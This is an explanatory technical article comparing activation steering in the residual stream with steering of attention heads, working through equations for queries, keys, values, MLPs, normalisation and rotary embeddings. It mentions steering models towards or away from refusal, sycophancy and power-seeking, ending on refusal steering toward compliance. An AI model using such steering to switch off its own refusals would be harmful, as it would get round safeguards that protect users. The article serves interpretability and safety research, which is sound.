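# Steering the residual stream and steering attention heads: what each changes in a transformer, and how far the side effects can be corrected

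## Where a steering vector can be added in a transformer

Activation steering changes how a large language model behaves while it runs. Before producing the next word, the model computes many intermediate numbers from the prompt, called activations. Steering adds a fixed list of numbers, the steering vector, to some of these activations without changing the model's weights. Researchers have used it to make models more truthful, more or less sycophantic, and more or less willing to refuse requests. It is appealing largely because it typically needs a few hundred examples and no retraining.

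In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (December 2023) told a Llama 2 chat model that people should eat only dessert at every meal and asked for its opinion. Adding a "sycophancy" vector produced a reply calling this a great idea, while subtracting the same vector produced one recommending a balanced diet.

Nearly all large language models are transformers, and a steering vector can be added at many places in a transformer. The location determines which later computations receive the change. Most work has used either the residual stream, a running vector that every layer takes as input and adds to, or the attention heads, which move information from one word to another.

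### One transformer layer

A transformer splits its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a vector of $d$ numbers. That vector starts the residual stream at the token's position. Each layer computes a new vector from the stream and adds it back. After the last layer, the model converts the stream at the final position into a score for every possible next token.

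A transformer layer has two parts: attention, which moves information between positions, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), a small non-linear network that works on each position separately. The equations below describe a "pre-norm" layer, which normalises the residual stream before each part. They follow *Don't Lose Focus* (Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026), in simpler notation.

Let $h_i$ be the residual stream at position $i$ as it enters the layer. The layer makes a normalised copy, rescaled to a standard size, while $h_i$ itself carries on alongside:

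$$z_i = \mathrm{LN}(h_i)$$

Each attention head multiplies the copy by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value:

$$q_i = z_i W_q, \qquad k_i = z_i W_k, \qquad v_i = z_i W_v$$

With $H$ heads in the layer, each of these vectors has $d' = d/H$ numbers. The head compares the query at position $i$ with the key at every position $j$ up to and including $i$. The softmax function then exponentiates the resulting scores and divides by their total, which gives positive attention weights that sum to one:

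$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d'}}, \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{j'} e^{s_{ij'}}}$$

Scores of 2 and 0 for two tokens, for instance, become weights of about 0.88 and 0.12. The head averages the values under these weights. An output matrix $W_o$ projects the average back to $d$ numbers, and the layer sums the results over its heads:

$$o_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij} v_j, \qquad a_i = \sum_{\text{heads}} o_i W_o$$

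The layer adds $a_i$ to the stream, then normalises again, runs the MLP and adds that output too:

$$g_i = h_i + a_i, \qquad m_i = \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{LN}(g_i)), \qquad h'_i = g_i + m_i$$

The result, $h'_i$, is the input to the next layer.

Current models differ from this outline in ways that matter for steering. The models in *MetaSteer* (Jafari, Xue and Salim, 2026) come from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, and all use rotary position embeddings, which rotate each query and key by an angle that depends on its position, so that the score also reflects the distance between two tokens. They also use grouped-query attention, in which several query heads share one set of keys and values. Gemma 2 also normalises the attention and MLP outputs before adding them to the residual stream.

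### How to compute the vector

The usual steering vector is a difference of means. Panickssery and colleagues named their version Contrastive Activation Addition, or CAA. They start from a multiple-choice question, such as whether the model consents to a change that would make it use more slang. One copy of the question ends with the letter of the answer that shows the behaviour, the other with the letter of the opposite answer. They record the residual stream at the answer letter in both copies, subtract one from the other, and average the differences over $n$ questions:

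$$r = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{p=1}^{n} \left( x_p^{+} - x_p^{-} \right)$$

Steering replaces $h$ with $h + \lambda r$ at a chosen layer. The steering strength $\lambda$ is positive to promote the behaviour and negative to suppress it.

Suppose an activation had only three entries. In one question the two copies give $(2, 1, 0)$ and $(0, 1, 1)$, a difference of $(2, 0, -1)$. In another they give $(3, 0, 2)$ and $(1, 2, 1)$, a difference of $(2, -2, 1)$. The mean difference is $r = (2, -1, 0)$. Adding $r$ at a strength of 2 changes a token's residual stream from $(1, 4, 2)$ to $(5, 2, 2)$. The third entries of the two differences, $-1$ and $1$, cancelled in the mean. Real activations have thousands of entries, many of them irrelevant to the behaviour, so Panickssery and colleagues used hundreds of questions to average out that noise. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023),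 published four months earlier, had built each vector from a single pair of prompts, such as one expressing love and one expressing hate. *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) still gives CAA, the averaged version, as an example of the common way to build a vector.

Researchers differ on which tokens should receive the steering vector. Panickssery and colleagues add it only at positions after the user's prompt, while *DISCO* (Torop, Masoomi and colleagues, 2025) defines steering as adding it at every position. The choice affects attention, because a prompt token that receives no vector keeps its original key.

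### The sites, in the order the computation meets them

We can use the same recipe at any point in the layer where we can record activations, not just in the residual stream. We compute a mean difference at that point and add it back there. Torop and colleagues did this at almost every available point, so their paper is the most convenient overview of the options.

| Site | Quantity changed | Method |
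|---|---|---|
| Attention input | $z_i$, for attention only | Communication Steering |
| Queries | $q_i$ | DISCO-Q |
| Keys | $k_j$ | None in regular use |
| Values | $v_j$ | DISCO-V |
| Head output | $o_i$ | Inference-Time Intervention (ITI) |
| Attention output | $a_i$ | Baseline in the DISCO experiments |
| Residual stream after attention | $g_i$ | Baseline in the DISCO experiments |
| MLP output | $m_i$ | Baseline in the DISCO experiments |
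| Residual stream after the layer | $h'_i$ | CAA |

A vector added at the attention input changes what attention computes in that layer but is not added to $h_i$ itself, so it affects the layer's MLP only through the attention output. Torop and colleagues call this Communication Steering, because attention is where tokens communicate. They knew of only one earlier paper that had tried it, as one setting in a hyperparameter search. Since multiplication by $W_q$, $W_k$ and $W_v$ is linear, adding $r$ to $z_i$ adds $rW_q$ to the query, $rW_k$ to the key and $rW_v$ to the value, and a single strength setting scales all three.

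DISCO can steer queries and values separately. DISCO-Q uses query-space steering, which adds a vector only to each head's queries, so within that head it can change only how much attention each token gets. DISCO-V adds a vector to the values, and because the attention weights sum to one, the weighted average of the values shifts by exactly that vector. DISCO-QV does both, with a separate strength for each.

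DISCO does not steer the keys because Torop and colleagues found that adding the same shift to every key has no effect, since it cancels in the softmax. However, their derivation leaves out rotary position embeddings. In a model that rotates its keys, a shift added before the rotation can affect near and distant tokens differently.

The next site, the head output, has a longer history. In June 2023 Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, added vectors to selected heads after the weighted average and before the output matrix, to make Llama models answer more truthfully. For a selected head, the output becomes

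$$o_i + \alpha \sigma \theta$$

where $\theta$ is the direction from false towards true answers, $\sigma$ is the spread of the head's activations along that direction, and $\alpha$ is the strength (a single number here, unrelated to the attention weights). Earlier activation editing had worked on the residual stream after the MLP. Li and colleagues moved into the heads so that they could leave irrelevant ones alone. The approach is still current: *IDEEA* (2026) starts from per-head mean differences at selected heads, and *LocUS* (2026) narrows the intervention further, to a subspace within each selected head.

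When a vector $r$ is added to a head's output, the output matrix turns it into $rW_o$, which the layer adds to the residual stream. *Are Audio-Language Models Listening?* (2026) computes this projection explicitly. It takes the difference in a head's output between real audio and silence, multiplies it by that head's slice of the output matrix, and adds the product to the residual stream just before the MLP. Adding the unprojected difference to the head's output would have had the same effect.

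Adding a given vector to the attention output $a_i$ produces the same $g_i$ as adding it to the residual stream after attention, because $g_i = h_i + a_i$. However, a mean difference taken at $a_i$ contains only what this layer's attention contributes, while one taken at $g_i$ contains everything the stream has accumulated so far. The same holds for the MLP output and the residual stream after the layer. In Gemma 2, the extra normalisation breaks the equivalence for a vector added before it. Papers can use the names of these sites interchangeably. For example, *Exploring Diverse Generation Paths via Inference-time Stiefel Activation Steering* (2026) describes one of its two sites as the MLP output in the text and as the residual stream in its results.

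The output matrix is also linear, so the mean difference at the attention output equals the sum of the heads' mean differences after projection. Steering every head in a layer at the same strength is therefore equivalent to steering the attention output, which adds a fixed vector to the residual stream. This makes a version of ITI that steers all heads equally a poor test of whether heads are a better site than the stream. ITI as Li and colleagues designed it avoids this equivalence by choosing heads and scaling each one separately.

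The last site is the residual stream after the layer, where CAA adds its vector. The 2023 activation-engineering paper steers at the input to a layer, which is the same place as the output of the previous layer. Jafari and colleagues describe the residual stream as the most common site for steering at run time. A vector added after a layer has no effect on that layer. It enters the next layer's normalisation, then that layer's queries, keys, values and MLP, and it stays in the stream for later layers.

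### What counts as steering well

Efficacy is how strongly the steered model shows the target behaviour. Luo and colleagues use another language model, GPT-4o, to grade responses from 1 to 4 for behaviours such as power-seeking. For truthfulness, they use a score that requires an answer to be both true and informative, since answering "I don't know" to every question would avoid all false statements.

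Utility is how well the steered model still does unrelated tasks. In the same experiments, these tasks are following precise instructions, answering science and commonsense questions, solving school-level maths problems and, in a separate test, finding a planted fact in a long text.

Coherence is whether the generated text is clear and makes sense. In *Steering at the Source*, Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) use GPT-4.1-mini to score it from 0 to 100, based on clarity and the absence of hallucination and confusion. It needs its own measure because a model can keep choosing the right letters in a multiple-choice test after its prose has become incoherent, as they observed with the general-knowledge test MMLU.

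All of these change with steering strength. Panickssery and colleagues capped their multipliers because larger ones made the text visibly worse. A comparison between sites therefore means little unless it matches them on efficacy or shows how efficacy and damage change at each site as the strength rises.

A clean correction uses an explicit rule to remove the part of a steering vector $r$ that harms utility while keeping the part that steers. The rule splits $r$ into $r_{\text{keep}} + r_{\text{harm}}$ and adds only $\lambda r_{\text{keep}}$. Turning down $\lambda$ is not a clean correction because it shrinks both parts. A clean correction requires an expression that links the vector to the harm, and steering must work mostly without the harmful directions.

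### The claim about the residual stream

Luo and colleagues argue that query-space steering provides such an expression and that residual-stream steering does not. A vector added to the queries adds exactly one term to each attention score, so researchers can work on that term to stop the vector from pulling attention away from important tokens. A perturbation of the residual stream, they write, "simultaneously alters queries, keys, values, and MLP outputs", so its effect on attention cannot be isolated in one term.

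They state the consequence in a weaker and a stronger form. In their discussion, they call extending the correction to the residual stream "less direct" and leave it to future work. In their results on Gemma, they claim that residual-stream steering "admits no clean isolable rerouting term to correct", where rerouting means a steering-induced shift of attention from some tokens to others. Their evidence for the stronger form is that CAA greatly reduces the model's utility. This shows that the uncorrected vector does damage, but not that the damage can't be removed, and they did not try to remove it.

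Two related claims are easy to confuse with this one. Jafari and colleagues say that a change to the residual stream reaches many downstream computations at once, which limits how specific steering can be. Izawa and colleagues hypothesise that such a change amplifies noise unrelated to the target behaviour. Both claims are about the size of the side effects, and both could be true of a vector whose side effects are easy to correct.

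The layer equations give some reason for caution about the list of altered quantities. The list includes keys, but an appendix by Luo and colleagues shows that adding the same vector to every key does not change the attention weights, again in equations without rotary embeddings. The listed quantities can also change when a vector is added to a head's output instead of the residual stream. The vector enters $g_i$, so it changes the input to the MLP of the same layer, and then the queries, keys, values and MLP outputs of the layers above.

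## How steering changes attention weights

Luo and colleagues begin their case against residual-stream steering with attention. Adding a vector to the residual stream changes both queries and keys, whereas query-space steering changes only the queries. In the plain layer described above, shifting every key by the same vector doesn't change the attention weights, because it adds the same amount to all of a query's scores and the softmax cancels it. In practice, the keys often shift by different amounts, for three separate reasons.

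### Steering the queries

Query-space steering replaces $q_i$ with $q_i + \lambda r_q$, where $r_q$ has as many entries as the head's queries. The attention score, which papers usually call the attention logit, becomes

$$\tilde s_{ij} = \frac{(q_i + \lambda r_q)\cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d'}} = s_{ij} + \delta_j, \qquad \delta_j = \frac{\lambda\, r_q \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d'}}$$

The only new term is $\delta_j$, which is the steering strength times the inner product of the steering vector and the key, divided by the square root of the head dimension. It depends on the token being attended to, not on the position attending to it, so if a token's key points along $r_q$, its score rises by the same amount at every later position.

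A gain in score raises a token's weight only if other tokens gain less. Adding the same number $c$ to every score in a row (one query's scores against all the keys it can see) changes nothing, because the factor $e^c$ appears in both the numerator and the denominator of the softmax:

$$\frac{e^{s_{ij}+c}}{\sum_{j'} e^{s_{ij'}+c}} = \frac{e^c\, e^{s_{ij}}}{e^c \sum_{j'} e^{s_{ij'}}} = \alpha_{ij}$$

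The number $c$ can differ from row to row, since the softmax treats each row separately. What matters is the difference between two tokens' shifts. Torop and colleagues write the effect as a ratio in their Proposition 1:

$$\frac{\tilde\alpha_{ij}}{\tilde\alpha_{ij'}} = \frac{\alpha_{ij}}{\alpha_{ij'}}\, e^{\delta_j - \delta_{j'}}$$

An example head has vectors with four entries, so $\sqrt{d'} = 2$. The query is $(1, 0, 0, 0)$ and the keys of three tokens are $(4, -2, 0, 0)$, $(2, 0, 0, 0)$ and $(0, 2, 0, 0)$. The scores are 2, 1 and 0, which give weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. A steering vector of $(0, 1, 0, 0)$ at strength 1 shifts the scores by $-1$, 0 and $+1$. All three scores become 1, so each token gets a third of the attention. Adding 5 to each original score would instead give 7, 6 and 5 and leave the original weights unchanged.

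The exponential makes the weights sensitive to steering strength. Without steering, the first token has 7.4 times the weight of the third. At strength 1 the two weights are equal, at strength 2 the third token has 7.4 times the weight of the first, and at strength 5 the third token gets 98% of the attention.

Luo and colleagues prove that the attention weights stay the same if and only if $r_q \cdot k_j$ has the same value for every token. A head uses its queries only to compute scores, so any part of $r_q$ at right angles to all the differences between keys has no effect on the model. The correction that Luo and colleagues propose builds on this condition.

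The formula also implies that steering queries can only redistribute attention among tokens already in the context. Torop and colleagues suggest that this limit explains a pattern in their results on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. On the multiple-choice version, steering queries raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B from 72.0% to 84.4%, while steering values raised it to 79.0%. On the open-ended version, value steering did better, with 83.1% of answers both true and informative, compared with 65.8% for query steering. Gemma 2 9B showed the same reversal, though query steering led by less than one point on multiple choice. The proposed explanation is that only the multiple-choice prompt contains the correct answer for a head to attend to. This is consistent with the formula, but Torop and colleagues offer it as a hypothesis and did not test it, for example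 by measuring attention to the correct option.

### Steering the attention input

Attention-input steering adds one vector $r$ to the normalised input $z$ at every position. The queries shift by $\lambda r_q$ with $r_q = rW_q$, and the keys shift by $\lambda r_k$ with $r_k = rW_k$. Multiplying out the new score gives the old score and three added terms:

$$\tilde s_{ij} = s_{ij} + \underbrace{\frac{\lambda\, q_i \cdot r_k}{\sqrt{d'}}}_{\text{same for every } j} + \underbrace{\frac{\lambda\, r_q \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d'}}}_{\delta_j} + \underbrace{\frac{\lambda^2\, r_q \cdot r_k}{\sqrt{d'}}}_{\text{same for every } i \text{ and } j}$$

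The first added term depends on the original query and the key shift, so it varies between queries but is constant along each row. The last depends only on the two shifts and is constant everywhere. Both cancel in the softmax, so the only added term left is $\delta_j$, the same term that query-space steering adds.

Suppose the intervention in the example also adds $(6, 4, 0, 0)$ to every key. The first added term is 3 and the last is 2, so every score rises by a further 5. The scores go from 2, 1 and 0 to 6, 6 and 6, so each token again gets a third of the attention. The key shift has no effect on the attention weights, even though it is several times longer than the query shift.

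Luo and colleagues give this four-term expansion in an appendix. Torop and colleagues reach the same result with separate vectors and strengths for queries, keys and values, so the key shift need not come from the same $r$ as the query shift. Adding the same vector to every key leaves the attention weights unchanged, whatever the vector is. The value shift does not affect the attention scores in its own layer. Luo and colleagues point out that with grouped-query attention, the argument applies to each query head separately.

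Torop and colleagues use the cancellation to prove a second proposition, that attention-input steering at strength $\lambda$ produces the same head outputs as steering queries and values separately, each at strength $\lambda$. The mean-difference vectors match because projecting a mean difference gives the mean difference of the projections. If this holds, the effect of attention-input steering on attention is as easy to isolate as that of query-space steering, even though attention-input steering changes both queries and keys.

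However, the proofs assume that every key in a row gains the same amount of score. Write the steered query as $\tilde q_i$ and the steered key as $k_j + \varepsilon_j$, where the shift $\varepsilon_j$ may now differ between tokens. The key change adds

$$\frac{\tilde q_i \cdot \varepsilon_j}{\sqrt{d'}}$$

to the score, and it cancels only if this number is the same for every token that position $i$ can see. The three exceptions below follow from that condition and the layer equations. Neither group derives them.

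### When only some tokens receive the vector

Panickssery and colleagues add their vector only after the user's prompt. A generated token then reads two kinds of keys: those of the prompt, which have not moved, and those of the response so far, which have. Setting normalisation and rotary embeddings aside for now, the key change raises the score of every steered token by

$$c_i = \frac{\lambda\,(q_i + \lambda r_q)\cdot r_k}{\sqrt{d'}}$$

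and leaves the scores of the prompt tokens alone. These are the two terms that cancelled before, including the one that grows with the square of the strength.

*RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026) contains a theorem about the same situation in image generators, where text tokens and image tokens share one attention operation. Shifting every text key by one vector multiplies the softmax numerator of each text token by the same factor and leaves the numerators of the image tokens unchanged. The factor cancels if a token attends only to text tokens. The theorem keeps the query fixed, but it doesn't have to, because a steered query can replace the original in the factor.

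The steered tokens therefore gain or lose attention as a block, and the key change does not alter the ratios within the block. If they would hold a share $m$ of the attention with the query change alone, the key change makes it

$$\frac{m\,e^{c_i}}{m\,e^{c_i} + 1 - m}$$

Suppose the first two tokens in the example belong to the prompt and the third is the one the model is processing. The query change gives the third token one third of the attention. If only its key changes, its share rises to 99% with $c_i = 5$, or 45% with $c_i = 0.5$. A negative $c_i$ would shift attention towards the prompt. The sign of $c_i$ depends on the query, so one steering vector can make some heads attend less to the prompt and others attend less to the response.

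This exception is avoidable. Steering every position, as Torop and colleagues do, removes it, and so does changing only the queries.

### When normalisation follows the vector

Both proofs add the vector after normalisation. CAA adds it to the residual stream, so the next layer normalises the sum of the stream and the vector. Torop and colleagues name this as one of two differences between steering the attention input and steering the previous layer's output. The other is that a vector added to the attention input does not stay in the stream.

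Llama models use root-mean-square normalisation, which divides a token's stream by the typical size of its entries and then applies learned scale factors. Let $\rho_j$ be that size before steering and $\tilde\rho_j$ the size after adding $\lambda r$, and treat the scale factors as part of the query and key matrices. The key becomes

$$\tilde k_j = \frac{\rho_j}{\tilde\rho_j}\, k_j + \frac{\lambda}{\tilde\rho_j}\, r_k$$

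The shift now differs between tokens, because a token with a large residual stream receives less of $r_k$ and because the original key also shrinks or grows. Suppose $\lambda r$ has size 3 and is at right angles to the streams of two tokens, which have sizes 4 and 40. After steering, the streams have sizes 5 and about 40.1. The first token's key keeps 80% of its original content, while the second token's key keeps 99.7% and receives an eighth as much of the added vector.

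The query changes in the same way. Putting the two together gives the full score:

$$\tilde s_{ij} = \frac{1}{\tilde\rho_i \tilde\rho_j}\left[\rho_i\rho_j\, s_{ij} + \frac{\lambda\rho_i\, q_i\cdot r_k + \lambda\rho_j\, r_q\cdot k_j + \lambda^2\, r_q\cdot r_k}{\sqrt{d'}}\right]$$

The brackets hold the same four terms as before, with each token's size restored. Dividing by $\tilde\rho_j$ makes the two formerly constant terms vary along the row, so they no longer cancel unless all the tokens have the same size after steering. If the sizes are close, the terms nearly cancel. In a model that also normalises each key after the projection, a similar problem arises even for a vector added at the attention input.

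The two sites differ more as steering strength grows, and at the extreme they have opposite effects. At the attention input, the gaps between scores grow in proportion to $\lambda$, so eventually one token receives nearly all the attention, as in the example at strength 5. In the residual stream, a large enough vector outweighs the original activation at each token. After normalisation, every position then carries almost the same input, so the keys are almost identical and the attention weights become nearly uniform. Researchers do not deliberately steer anywhere near these limits, but the limits show that a head's response to weak residual-stream steering is a poor guide to its response to strong steering, since the same vector can first sharpen attention and then flatten it.

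### When the model rotates its keys

To apply rotary position embeddings, a head splits each query and key into pairs of entries and turns each pair at its own rate, by an angle proportional to the token's position. With $R_t$ for the rotation at position $t$, the query at position $i$ becomes $R_i q_i$ and the key at position $j$ becomes $R_j k_j$. Undoing one rotation and applying another leaves only the difference between them, an identity that *Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize* (2026) uses in its proofs. The score is therefore

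$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i^\top R_{j-i}\, k_j}{\sqrt{d'}}$$

Attention-input steering shifts the queries and keys before the rotation. The expansion again has four terms, but each now contains the rotation:

$$\tilde s_{ij} = s_{ij} + \frac{\lambda\, q_i^\top R_{j-i}\, r_k + \lambda\, r_q^\top R_{j-i}\, k_j + \lambda^2\, r_q^\top R_{j-i}\, r_k}{\sqrt{d'}}$$

The first and last added terms no longer stay constant along a row, because $R_{j-i}$ changes with the distance between the two tokens. Within one pair of entries that turns by an angle $\theta$ per token, the first of them is proportional to

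$$\cos\big((j-i)\,\theta + \varphi\big)$$

where $\varphi$ is the angle between the query and the key shift before rotation. The key shift thus adds a wave to the scores that rises and falls with distance.

How much of the shift cancels depends on how fast the pair turns. In the usual scheme, pair number $p$ turns by $\theta_p = b^{-2(p-1)/d'}$ per token, for a fixed base $b$. With $b = 10{,}000$ and 128 entries per head, the fastest pair completes a turn in about 6 tokens and the slowest in about 54,000. Suppose a key shift would add 5 to every score without rotation. If all of it lies in the fastest pair, with $\varphi = 0$, it adds 5 to the current token's score, 2.7 to the previous token's and $-2.1$ to the one before that. If those three tokens originally scored 0, 1 and 2, in the same order, the current token's share of the attention rises from 9% to 78%. If the shift lies in the slowest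 pair, it adds 5.0 to all three scores, and the weights do not change.

Both derivations leave out rotary embeddings, though Torop and colleagues say in a footnote that their arguments extend to this case with "minor modifications". This is right for the query half of Proposition 1. Query-space steering still adds a single term, which now uses the rotated key, so a token's gain depends on how far away it is. The key half needs a larger change. A key shift cancels exactly if it enters after the rotation, because the rotated query then has the same inner product with the shift at every position. But a vector added at the attention input or in the residual stream always enters before the rotation, so the second proposition, which relies on the key half, is only approximate for the Llama and Gemma models in their experiments.

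Torop and colleagues took Proposition 1 to rule out steering the keys, but in a model with rotary embeddings, shifting every key by the same vector would change the attention weights. In an appendix, they report that a simple classifier could reliably separate examples with and without a behaviour in a larger share of the key spaces than of the head-output spaces. The same finding for queries and values was part of their reason for steering those two. A common key shift probably wouldn't steer well, though. The wave it adds to the attention scores depends only on the query and the distance, so it could favour near tokens over far ones but not relevant tokens over irrelevant ones.

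Rotation also changes the effect of very strong steering in the residual stream. *Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings* (2025) proves that, outside trivial cases, a rotary head attends unevenly even when every position has the same input. A very strong steering vector would make the inputs nearly identical, so attention would depend only on the distance between positions.

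### How much of the key change survives

Which exceptions apply depends on the method. For models with rotary embeddings, they are as follows.

| Method | Some keys get no vector | Normalisation follows the vector | Rotation affects the key shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query-space steering | No key change | No key change | No key change |
| Attention-input steering at every position | No | No | Yes |
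| CAA at every position | No | Yes | Yes |
| CAA after the prompt only | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Head-output steering is not in the table because it acts after the head has computed its attention weights. It does not change the queries or keys of its own layer, so it can affect attention only in later layers.

CAA changes both queries and keys. Much of the key change may cancel in the first layer that reads the vector, but not all of it does. The remainder is a bias toward steered or unsteered tokens as a group, a rescaling that depends on the size of each token's stream, and a bias toward certain distances. Its size depends on how much the streams differ in size and on how the key shift divides between fast and slow pairs. Neither Luo and colleagues nor Torop and colleagues measured these two quantities, so we can't tell from the algebra whether the remainder causes a small or large part of the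 damage.

Luo and colleagues are right that residual-stream steering doesn't change attention scores by a single added term that could be corrected. Normalisation multiplies the old score as well as adding to it, so even the part of the change that comes from the queries isn't a separate added term. However, the full score has an explicit formula, and every quantity in it is available while the model runs. The lack of a single term therefore complicates a correction within this layer's attention but doesn't rule it out.

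## How steering changes values, MLP outputs and normalisation

Adding a steering vector to the residual stream changes the attention weights, the values and the input to the MLP. It also changes the stream's norm, so normalisation rescales everything else in the stream.

### Values

As with DISCO-V, a vector added to every value passes through the head unchanged, because the attention weights sum to one. With $r_v = rW_v$, and $\tilde\alpha_{ij}$ for the weights after steering:

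$$\sum_j \tilde\alpha_{ij}\,(v_j + \lambda r_v) = \sum_j \tilde\alpha_{ij}\, v_j + \lambda r_v$$

Any change steering makes to the attention weights affects only the first term. The output matrix turns the second term into $\lambda r W_v W_o$, which the head adds to the residual stream at every position. This vector depends only on the steering vector and the model's parameters, so we can compute it without running the model.

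Rotary embeddings do not disturb the identity because they leave the values alone. Normalisation does. Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, include it in their derivation. If $\rho_j$ and $\tilde\rho_j$ are again the sizes of token $j$'s stream before and after steering, the output is

$$\tilde o_i = \sum_j \tilde\alpha_{ij}\,\frac{\rho_j}{\tilde\rho_j}\, v_j + \lambda\left(\sum_j \frac{\tilde\alpha_{ij}}{\tilde\rho_j}\right) r_v$$

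The sum in brackets is a single positive number, so the shift always points along $r_v$ and only its size depends on the text. In the earlier example, the two tokens' streams have sizes 5 and about 40 after steering. A position that gives all its attention to the first token gets a shift of $0.2\,\lambda r_v$, and one that gives it all to the second gets about $0.025\,\lambda r_v$.

The shift also varies if the method skips the prompt, as CAA does, because only the steered tokens then contribute to the sum. Ignoring normalisation, a position that gives 90% of its attention in one head to the prompt receives a tenth of the full shift through that head.

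Luo and colleagues list the values among the things that residual-stream steering changes simultaneously. Steering rescales the original values, but the rest of its effect on them is easy to isolate because it adds one known direction per head, multiplied by one number per position.

### The MLP

The MLP has no such formula. It consists of thousands of hidden units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the normalised input, applies a non-linear function to it, and adds a fixed vector, scaled by the result, to the output. In the simplest version, the non-linear function is a threshold that returns the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise.

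Suppose steering adds 2 to one unit's input at every token. The effect depends on where the unit started:

| Input before steering | Output, unsteered | Output, shift of 2 | Output, shift of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| −1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |

At the first token, the unit stays inactive despite the shift of 2. At the second, the shift pushes the unit past its threshold, so it starts adding its vector to the stream. At the third, the unit was already active, and its output rises by the full 2. Doubling the steering strength activates the unit at the first token, triples the change in output at the second and doubles it at the third.

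We can still find the change at any token by running the MLP with and without the vector and subtracting. But we can't split the steered output into the old output and a term that depends only on the steering vector, as we could for the values. A linear approximation works at low strength, but its slope differs from token to token. The MLPs in Llama, Gemma and Qwen models use a smooth function instead of a hard threshold and multiply its result by a second weighted sum of the same input. The vector therefore changes both factors, so their product contains terms that grow with the square of the strength.

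Steering an attention head also changes the input to the MLP in the same layer, because any change to the head's output reaches that MLP, even one that starts in the queries. Steering the residual stream and steering a head differ in the size and direction of the shift the MLP receives.

### Normalisation

Normalisation divides the stream by its size, so lengthening the stream with a steering vector weakens everything else in it. If the vector is at right angles to the stream and $t$ times as long, the new length is $\sqrt{1+t^2}$ times the old one. After rescaling, the original content keeps this fraction of its strength:

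$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+t^2}}$$

A vector half as long as the stream leaves 89%, one as long as the stream leaves 71%, and one twice as long leaves 45%. A vector that points partly against the stream can instead shorten it, and normalisation then amplifies the rest. For example, a vector half as long as the stream and at 120 degrees to it would strengthen the content at right angles to the vector by 15%.

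Vectors added after normalisation, as in attention-input steering, avoid this effect where they enter. Head-output steering is still subject to it, because the model normalises the stream again before the MLP.

Normalisation can weaken the steering vector as well as the rest of the stream. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026) trained steering vectors by reinforcement learning, rewarding the model for correct answers to maths problems. They trained one vector at a time, at the output of a single layer, and measured mean accuracy on six maths benchmarks. Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored only about 21% with a vector at layer 23 or 24, compared with 35.5% at layer 22 and 38.2% at layer 25. When they trained a vector just after the normalisation at the start of layer 25, accuracy largely recovered. They do not explain why this normalisation has such a strong effect.

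### Whether to preserve the length

One response to these effects is spherical steering, which turns the residual stream towards the steering direction without changing its length. It assumes that a concept is represented by an activation's direction, not its length. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, tested both the assumption and the method on seven Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They steered the residual stream at every token, three quarters of the way through each model, using mean-difference vectors for truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity.

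The results supported this rationale. Simple classifiers detected the concepts about equally well from normalised and raw activations, and performed near chance when given only the activations' length.

To test the method, Aparin and Gaintseva compared spherical steering with a version of plain addition that chooses a separate strength for each token, so that both reach the same angle. They measured the angle by its cosine, $\gamma$, which is 0 when the stream is at right angles to the steering direction and 1 when the two are parallel. They also tried spherical steering followed by multiplying the stream's length by a constant. For a stream that starts at right angles to the steering direction, the three methods do the following at $\gamma = 0.7$:

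| Method | Length of the stream | Original content left in the stream |
|---|---|---|
| Spherical steering | 100% | 71% |
| Spherical steering, length × 1.2 | 120% | 86% |
| Addition matched for angle | 140% | 100% |

At this strength, keeping the length exactly the same did the most damage. Aparin and Gaintseva measured the damage by perplexity, which is lower when the model predicts ordinary text better. Multiplying the length by 1.2 lowered perplexity by a factor of about 1.8, while scores for the target behaviour stayed within about 2.5 percentage points across the lengths they tried. Matched addition also had much lower perplexity than spherical steering and often higher accuracy on MMLU. Spherical steering does this damage when the turn is large. At a moderate angle, $\gamma = 0.5$, it scored highest of all the methods on the target behaviour.

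Aparin and Gaintseva hypothesise that the length of a token's vector determines how much information it can represent, and that a strongly steered stream of fixed length can represent little besides the steering. A more mechanical explanation may follow from the layer equations. Normalisation removes any difference in length, so the next layer's attention gets the same input from all three methods. The methods differ in the stream to which that layer adds its output. Spherical steering has cut the original content of that stream to 71%, so whatever later layers add is larger relative to that content.

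Under either explanation, restoring the original length after ordinary CAA should also do harm, but Aparin and Gaintseva found that it changed little. The difference may lie in which tokens' streams turn, though nobody has tested this. CAA adds the same vector everywhere, so it barely turns a very large stream, while spherical steering turns every token's stream to the same angle. In Llama and Qwen models, the first token's stream has an unusual length and other tokens attend to it heavily, so a large change there could be especially harmful.

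The results come from only one layer per model. The largest multiplier tested was 1.2, so the best value could be higher. Still, the results show that a change in length is not harmful in itself, so a correction need not remove it.

In the same study, Aparin and Gaintseva also measured how much the residual stream vector's length varies between tokens, which affects how much of the key change cancels in attention. Lengths were fairly similar in the middle and later layers of the Llama and Qwen models but varied much more in Gemma 2, so the key change probably cancels less completely there. This inference is indirect because they compared tokens from different texts, whereas the cancellation depends on tokens within one text.

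### Which paths carry refusal steering

Cheng and colleagues investigated which of the changes made by a residual-stream vector produce the steered behaviour, using refusal in Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 3 8B. They added a mean-difference vector to the residual stream at one layer near the middle of each model, at every token, and steered both towards refusing and towards complying.

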